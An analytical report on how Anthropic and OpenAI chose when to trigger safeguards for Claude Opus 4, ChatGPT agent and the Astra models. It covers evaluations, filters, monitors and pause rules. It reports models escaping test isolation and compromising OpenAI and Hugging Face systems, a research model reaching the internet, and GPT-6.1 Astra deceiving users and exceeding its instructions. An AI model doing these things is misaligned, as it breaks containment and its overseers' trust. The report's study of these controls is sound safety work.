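Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorts safeguards into levels, in September 2023. Every model before Claude Opus 4 had the baseline level, ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defenses that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop criminal gangs and terrorist organizations. It doesn't require security that can stop a state that targets the company specifically.

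Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach that threshold, even with improvements that outsiders could readily add after release. The company had to map the likely routes to harm and make a compelling case that it had missed no important one. It also needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, even when researchers with a realistic attacker's resources tried to elicit them from a version that didn't refuse requests. It also had to forecast how far results might improve before the next round of tests.

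Anthropic promised that if it couldn't show all this, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." In a footnote, it said it expected a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. Under this rule-out standard, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

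OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can find that the model has crossed the High threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research.

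The framework doesn't require the group to assume the worst if doubt remains. The closest it comes is a promise to start work on safeguards "if a covered system appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even before a formal decision. That obliges OpenAI to begin the work early, but not to hold back a release until the work is finished. As written, the framework is therefore closer to a rule-in standard with early preparation. But it doesn't state how strong the evidence for "High" must be, so the company's leaders were free to act on weak evidence, as they did in July 2025.

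### Claude Opus 4: a result near the limit

Anthropic started building the safeguards before it had the results. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed below the threshold but improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next top model at the higher level even if it hadn't established that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them. Early preparation also made the eventual decision easier, because money already spent on building a filter no longer counts toward the cost of switching it on, which lowers the trigger probability.

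The most direct evidence about Claude Opus 4 came from a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's test results, gives average scores of 25 percent for the internet group and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4, each with a margin of 13 points. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the average score by 2.53, while Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, multiplied it by 1.70.

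Anthropic's analysis had suggested that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was below both limits, and every participant made errors that the graders considered critical. Anthropic nonetheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That judgment was reasonable because the factor would have been 2.8 if the internet group's true average had been 22.5 percent instead of 25. In groups this small, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

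The upper limit is harder to interpret because five times a baseline of 25 percent would be 125 percent, as Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had not explained whether a score above 100 percent was possible.

The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
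|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Factor above 2.8 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% is reassuring) | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Above 80% (below 50% is reassuring) | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Workable design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved | Not achieved |
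| Four public tests of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The virology tasks gave a model five attempts to complete a realistic series of steps toward obtaining a virus. Claude Opus 4 exceeded the level of concern on one of them. It also beat the experts on the image questions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done the same, so that test no longer helped separate safe models from dangerous ones. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than its predecessor, which had scored 18. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found that it made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

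In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, emphasized the planning trial and described performance with Claude Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. That comparison is fair, but it measures how much better the plans were, not whether anyone could have carried them out.

The decision on Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much judgment a rule-out standard leaves to the company. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 even though both of its virology scores were in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rule requires additional evaluation. The planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, and the company still planned further analysis. Other evidence was reassuring, including the specialists' finding that the model was clearly less capable than Claude Opus 4. But some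 probability of danger remained, and Anthropic accepted it. Anthropic's unstated trigger probability must have been between its estimates for the two models.

### ChatGPT agent: a series of small steps

OpenAI had less direct evidence about novices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run a human trial of this sort. OpenAI relied mainly on question sets and expert judgment, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

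ChatGPT agent scored between 63 and 80 percent on questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print. A biologist at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates scored 63 percent, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80 percent. Asked to find errors in 108 laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42 percent. On 350 virology questions with images, it did no better than its predecessors, though all the models beat the human average of 40 percent.

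ChatGPT agent's clearest advance was in finding and combining scattered information. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risk, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent also partly succeeded at a task that involved evading a safety control to obtain a pathogen, and it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It failed on 15 hard virology questions of another kind, as o3 had.

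Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This evidence fits poorly with a "High" classification, because that level concerns novices. The tests showed no sign of "Critical" capability, the next level up.

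OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the classification as a "precautionary approach". It chose this approach because earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of "High" and each new one was a little better. No single improvement looked decisive, so a developer that waited for one dramatic result might never get it, but OpenAI believed that enough small improvements would still take a model over the threshold.

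A month earlier, OpenAI had predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach "High", and had rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Fortune, 2025).

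In the same June announcement, OpenAI placed o3 below "High", although o3 had by then outscored the average expert virologist on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. If they were right, similar models received different classifications in the spring of 2025, at least partly because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had to rule the danger out. The practical difference was smaller than the difference in classification, because OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3.

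### What the safeguards did and what they cost

Both companies relied mainly on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Anthropic's filters are language models that check each prompt and answer in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and permitted uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the filters to tell them apart. The filters are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions. Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker gains little from extracting one isolated fact.

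OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests for weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. It also added two monitors. A fast one checks all traffic for biology-related content and sends it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. The company bans users who try to make biological weapons, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

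Neither company published a total cost, but there are some clues.

Anthropic expected only "moderate compute overhead" from its filters and gave no percentage. OpenAI gave no figure either, but it limits the compute needed by running the slower monitor only on conversations that the faster one flags.

**Wrongly blocked requests.** Anthropic accepted that its filters might "occasionally affect legitimate queries" and offered exemptions to vetted organizations. OpenAI published error rates for its two monitors. In tests meant to resemble ordinary traffic, about 26 percent of what the fast monitor flagged was unrelated to biology, but those mistakes only triggered a second check by the slower monitor, whose mistakes could block legitimate requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35 percent of what the slower monitor flagged should have been allowed, and it missed about 16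 percent of what it should have caught. Ordinary conversations are easier to classify but contain far fewer dangerous requests, so the share of blocks that are mistaken in real use could be higher or lower than 35 percent. OpenAI deliberately chose settings that would block some safe uses in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

**Security.** Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorize access to them and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, the limit would make copying them out slow, giving the company a chance to notice a theft. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. For a company of 1,000 people, that is 50 to 100 salaries a year, probably more than the filters'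 mistakes cost.

The safeguards were imperfect but still useful. The British government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven before release. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates also tried to extract dangerous material. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits and 25 were complaints that the agent had been too cautious.

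OpenAI also gave novices hour-long quizzes about making two biological agents, abrin and anthrax. On abrin they averaged 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without it. On anthrax they averaged 36.9 percent with it and 37.8 percent without it. The participants used the agent with its safeguards on, so the small differences may only mean that the safeguards worked, and they don't show that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

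### Lowering the bar for security

Anthropic decides both when its safeguards apply and what they consist of. On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it put into effect a version of its policy that made part of ASL-3 easier to meet. The security standard no longer had to stop theft by employees who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote, but Greenblatt doubted that it was small, since outsiders could not know how many employees could get such access. The earlier text had already excluded some insiders, but only highly sophisticated ones working for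 a state.

Other critics cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded that promise. Its staff added that the current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, and that they had tested Claude Opus 4 for them. Both statements are true, but they don't fully answer the complaint, because the original promise also covered the tests that would warn of those abilities, and the 2025 policy left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

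The security change is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a trigger probability. A company can keep a strict rule about when it must act and still weaken the rule by reducing what the rule requires. In the expected-cost rule, Anthropic kept the trigger the same but lowered both the cost of the precaution (*C*) and the share of harm it prevents (*e*). That may have been sensible, since defending against trusted insiders is expensive. But the company made the change just before it had to meet the standard, and no outsider had to approve it. Later events have not made the policy's promises look more durable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite its most significant update yet.

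### What probability the companies had in mind

Neither company published a probability that its model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic may have had one, because its system card mentions a probabilistic model it used to estimate how test results translate into real-world help. Anthropic did not release that estimation model or its output, so outsiders can judge only from the published wording.

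Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 was "unlikely" to reach the threshold, and couldn't. In everyday speech "unlikely" can mean any probability below 50 percent, but a cautious safety team might want one below 5 percent. In a later account of the decision, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. The company could naturally have written this if it put the probability at 10 percent, and the statement would still have been accurate at 60 percent. At 95 percent, it would presumably have announced that the model had crossed the threshold. Its wording is therefore compatible with any probability from about 5 to 90 percent.

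OpenAI's wording is no more precise. Lacking "definitive evidence" rules out only near certainty, and describing earlier models as "on the cusp" suggests more than a remote possibility. A probability anywhere from perhaps 10 to 90 percent would fit both phrases.

The vagueness of "we cannot rule it out" probably did little harm for these precautions. In the earlier worked example, the trigger was 1.25 percent for $50 million filters and 2.9 percent for a $200 million package of filters and user vetting. Both are below 5 percent, the bottom of Anthropic's range. But those costs were illustrative, and the package's trigger would pass 5 percent if the package cost more than $350 million. For a long delay, with a trigger of 80 percent, the phrase would have been useless as a guide.

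Part of the uncertainty was about definitions. Even if Anthropic had known that Claude Opus 4 multiplied a novice's chances of success by exactly 3.5, it wouldn't have known whether the model could "significantly help", because 3.5 is between the factor the company considered acceptable and the one it considered clearly dangerous. More testing can't resolve this. Until someone decides how much help is too much, a probability that the model "has the capability" has no definite meaning.

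### The trial with 153 novices

Three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg concluded that the available tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified", because the same tests couldn't rule out the danger. In their view, evidence about physical work was missing, since written plans and multiple-choice questions don't show whether someone can keep cells alive.

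The novice trial that surprised the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study came closest to supplying this evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, close to the people described in both companies' thresholds. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

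Half of the participants could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. These models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial tested Anthropic's worry fairly directly. ChatGPT agent isn't listed, so the trial is evidence about OpenAI's decision only through similar models such as o3.

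The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nine people completed all three, four with AI and five without. This is a *null result*, meaning the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did do better on some smaller measures. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical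 task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The upper end of that range is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Anthropic's number compares scores for written plans, while the range compares success in the laboratory, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, the laboratory result somewhat supports the view that Claude Opus 4's impressive planning score overstated its practical help. So does the participants' experience, since the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

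### How much a null result proves

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial too small to detect anything but a very large effect. It would have had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

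Bayes' rule gives a sense of what the null result was worth. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 30 percent chance that AI tripled a novice's odds, and a 70 percent chance that it made no difference. A null result would occur 27 percent of the time in the first case and about 95 percent of the time in the second:

P(tripled | null) = (0.3 × 0.27) / (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

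The probability falls from 30 to about 11 percent. For a doubling of the odds, it falls only to about 22 percent. The actual counts slightly favored the internet group, so they are somewhat stronger evidence against an effect than this calculation assumes, but they still leave room for a moderate one. A probability of 11 percent is above the 2.9 percent trigger in the earlier example, so someone who had used that trigger would have kept the safeguards after reading the results.

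The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But a determined attacker could work for more than eight weeks and would have a stronger motive to learn to use the models well. Participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case or of what later models can do.

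The experiment's results came out in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. Waiting for just the raw results would still have meant holding the model back for three months. In May 2025, Anthropic's practical options were to release the model with the new filters, release it without them, or withhold it during an experiment that turned out to be inconclusive. Releasing it with the filters looks like the best of the three.

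Both decisions may well have been false alarms. The trial makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices much practical help, although no one has shown that the danger was absent. A company that acts at a probability of 5 or 10 percent should expect most of its alarms to be false. In these cases, the precautions required some extra computing and a larger security staff, and they irritated some biologists.

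The companies also benefited from the safeguards even if the models were harmless, because the safeguards were already working when stronger models arrived. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but instead it extended them to later models. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic applied the same protections and treated the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons.

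## OpenAI's Astra, 2026: training paused on preliminary evidence

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might be capable of major cyberattacks. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. It said "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time," but didn't claim that the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI had made a similar admission about ChatGPT agent a year earlier, but for the "High" level, which calls for safeguards before release. "Critical", the top level, calls for safeguards during development.

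OpenAI took 25 days to determine whether Astra met the Critical threshold. On August 18 it described how it had slowed its training. On August 28 it restarted a large training run it had paused, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

### What "Critical" requires

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model before Astra to get a published cyber rating, had reached only High, which covers automating and scaling up existing kinds of attack. Attacks that use unknown flaws are scarce and hard to predict. OpenAI warns in its framework that one person with a Critical model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

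At the Critical level, OpenAI promised in 2025 to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt could in principle end within a day, because the company only has to specify these measures. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the company judges what is sufficient. The halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and on August 7 OpenAI hadn't concluded that Astra had. For a model that is only "forecasted to reach" the level, the framework calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards.

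OpenAI drew up stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, and better protection for the model's weights. It then paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Some training and evaluation met them and continued. Eleven days later, "a significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

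There is a good case for pausing only part of the work. A complete halt would have stopped the tests that could show whether Astra was dangerous and the research on making it safer. It would also have cost much more, and the only added protection would have been against the risk remaining in work that already met the controls. In the earlier example, delay was worthwhile only when the probability of a dangerous capability was above 80 percent, because filters and vetting, which were cheaper, had already removed most of the harm.

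But that argument depends on the controls working, and outsiders had little way to check. OpenAI wrote the controls and decided which jobs met them. It had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still describing how the framework would change. OpenAI was therefore deciding what its most demanding level required while deciding whether Astra had reached that level.

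### Two causes of the slowdown

In July, a few weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI learned that its existing controls could fail. During internal tests of cyberattack ability, some of its models, not including Astra, got past the barriers meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities.

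OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the statement of August 18, gives both the incident and the Astra evaluations as reasons for slowing down. Together with the company's other statements, it allows a fairly clear division of the precautions:

| Precaution | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
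| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Hugging Face incident |
| Pause on Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Astra evaluations |
| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Astra evaluations |
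| Longer hold on the largest training run | Both |

*Reinforcement learning* is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident, not to the Astra evaluations, although the pause covered some of Astra's own training. The longer hold, which affected future versions of Astra, is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI kept it in place while it secured the training environment and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

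After July, OpenAI didn't have to estimate the probability that its models could escape from a test environment, because some of them had done it. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed those escapes. The evidence about Astra was uncertain, and in response OpenAI paused only its work on Astra. This fits the expected-cost rule that a lower probability justifies a less disruptive precaution.

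The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on capability thresholds. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so the breach came from models without that rating. The harm depended on how the models behaved and how well the company contained them, as well as on their capabilities. In the expected-cost rule, behavior and containment both affect *q*, the probability of catastrophe given the capability. A company that measures only *p* can miss the danger from a moderately capable model that is badly contained.

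OpenAI's tests of Astra carried a similar danger. A biology evaluation usually asks questions or sets harmless laboratory tasks, but a cyber evaluation often asks a model to break into something with its usual refusals switched off, so the test itself can cause damage if the barriers fail. Developers have to consider that risk before running another test on a model like Astra, and it made sense for OpenAI to secure its test environments first.

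### What slowing down cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a dollar amount. OpenAI said it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The largest run was on hold for longer and restarted on August 28, but OpenAI didn't say when that hold began. The company still held back some smaller experimental runs after the restart.

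The delay to Astra's release also can't be measured, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Astra went on sale in September as GPT-6 Astra, so the delay was probably weeks or a few months.

Monitoring is the only precaution with a published estimate of its overhead. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a *token* (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which take more computing to run. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the *inference* (running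 a model to produce output) being monitored, though this varies widely between jobs.

That is less than a fifth of the company's total computing. If monitored inference made up half the total, the overhead would be 10 percent. A company that spent $1 billion a year on monitored inference would pay about $200 million for the monitoring. If the monitoring prevented half the harm from a model with the dangerous capability, and *q* × L were $10 billion, the illustrative figure used earlier, the trigger probability would be $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4 percent, which is far short of proof that a model is dangerous.

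When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff in safety, security and research. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a rule-out standard applied to a single job rather than to a whole model. Stopping one job for a few hours delays work only slightly, so it is reasonable to do so even at a very low probability of a real breach. The company can tolerate many false alarms as long as its staff keep responding to them.

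The precautions also burden customers. OpenAI warned that the released model's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People who defend computer systems have the most to lose, because they need the same skill at finding flaws that attackers want. Delaying a new model by a month might slow research in biology, but in cybersecurity it also leaves flaws open that defenders could have fixed. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favor defense. If that is right, C for cyber precautions is higher than the lost revenue alone, and an unnecessary delay could itself lead to successful attacks.

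### The threshold confirmed

OpenAI's September 1 statement, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes the evidence that settled the matter. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combined them into working attacks.

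These results took less than a month and answered the kind of question that the nine-month trial with 153 novices couldn't answer about biology. An attack on software either works or fails, and testers can try it on a copy of the real target. Because the test task is very close to the dangerous one, another test is more useful than in biology, and waiting for it makes more sense.

Applying the definition still took some judgment, because it requires success against "many" critical systems and OpenAI described attacks on only one browser and one operating system in any detail. Whether that counts as "many" depends partly on how easily the same skill carries over to other systems, such as the software that runs a power station. OpenAI had said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organizations, but in its September statement it named no outside body that confirmed the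 rating.

OpenAI decided at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first. Other people would get a model that refused more requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

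The share of attempts that succeed fell by about four fifths, which is a large improvement. But if each attempt has an 8.5 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who makes eight attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone would be a poor defense, so OpenAI combined them with filters and closer monitoring of users it considers risky.

The company also checked whether Astra would repeat the behavior seen in July. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. By this measure Astra was safer to run, even though it was more capable and had a higher *p*, because it was less likely to cause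 harm unprompted. But by the rule of three, finding no attempts in a limited number of tests doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

### Whether the result vindicates the early trigger

OpenAI was probably right to act on August 7, but the September finding that Astra was Critical is weak evidence for that. A badly reasoned precaution can prove necessary by luck, and a false alarm would not necessarily have made this decision wrong. The decision should be judged by what the company knew at the time and what it gave up by taking the precautions.

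The result says more about how strong the evidence already was. Suppose an outsider thought it equally likely that OpenAI's "cannot rule out" meant a probability of 10 percent or one of 80 percent. After learning that Astra was Critical, the outsider should put the chance that it meant 80 percent at:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

So the confirmation suggests that Astra was a fairly clear case by August 7, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has a low trigger. A company that acts at a 3 percent probability and one that waits for 70 percent will both act at 80 percent, so that case alone can't distinguish them. False alarms are more informative, since a company that never has any is probably waiting too long. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent may both have been false alarms, so they are better evidence than Astra that companies will act on a modest probability.

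The rating established that Astra had the capability, which concerns *p*, but it doesn't show that the precautions prevented any harm. Whether Astra would have caused serious harm in those 25 days under the old controls depends on *q*, and whether the new controls would have stopped it depends on *e*. The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that *q* wasn't negligible, though the damage fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

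The case for acting early is that a false alarm would have done little harm. If later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of some work on one model. It would have kept the more secure systems, which it needed anyway after July and would have needed for the next model. When a company will have to buy a safeguard soon whatever the test results, acting early only moves the expense forward a little, so the trigger probability should be low.

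### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of capability tests

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That makes the failure more serious, since a model that works alone for longer gives people fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions.

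OpenAI based this decision on alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Four weeks earlier, it had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one version evidently doesn't carry over to the next. Once a company accepts that its models are Critical, *p* is close to 1 and no longer helps distinguish one release from another. Decisions then depend on how likely the model is to misuse its abilities, how likely people are to misuse them, and how well the safeguards work.

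OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, as a probability or in any other form. Shelving the model was a less expensive precaution than it looks. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement, and by mid-November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that produces new models every few weeks gives up little by rejecting one, so it can set a low threshold for doing so.

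### Safeguards by November 2026

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI. A safety-case rule would still reverse the burden of proof, because developers would need evidence of safety to proceed with a training run, whereas in August OpenAI needed signs of danger before it restricted work on Astra.

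When the proposal appeared, OpenAI was in its second pause of the season, which began on September 20 after a research model gained limited internet access. EconoTimes reports that the company's monitors detected the model's activity, so the expensive monitoring helped bring about the pause. But the episode also showed that the barriers rebuilt after July still had gaps.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, employee use, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. According to EconoTimes, models train without live internet access during research, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model does reach the internet, the monitoring system automatically pauses its work. Staff can also order a halt, which takes effect within 35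 seconds. If the control system fails, the models' output stops. Before employees can use a model with access to company systems, OpenAI tests the model's behavior and checks that monitors can catch unsafe actions.

Automatic pauses avoid the risk that managers under pressure will hesitate to stop valuable work, which no written threshold can remove. They suit precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. People still need to make larger decisions, such as whether to cancel a product, because a single alarm shouldn't trigger those automatically.

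Those people mostly work for OpenAI, but the company has begun to let others check some of the evidence. On November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. That same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state says are at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

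By then a Critical rating was no longer unusual, as both GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol had one. In 2025 OpenAI had written its rule for Critical models as a reason to stop development until it knew what safeguards they needed. Within three months of the first Critical rating, the rule covered the company's ordinary product line.

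## Anthropic's 2026 policy: from ruling out a capability to arguing about risk

In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the rule-out standard under which it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The new policy requires the company to publish regular assessments of how much risk its models pose and whether the benefits justify that risk.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

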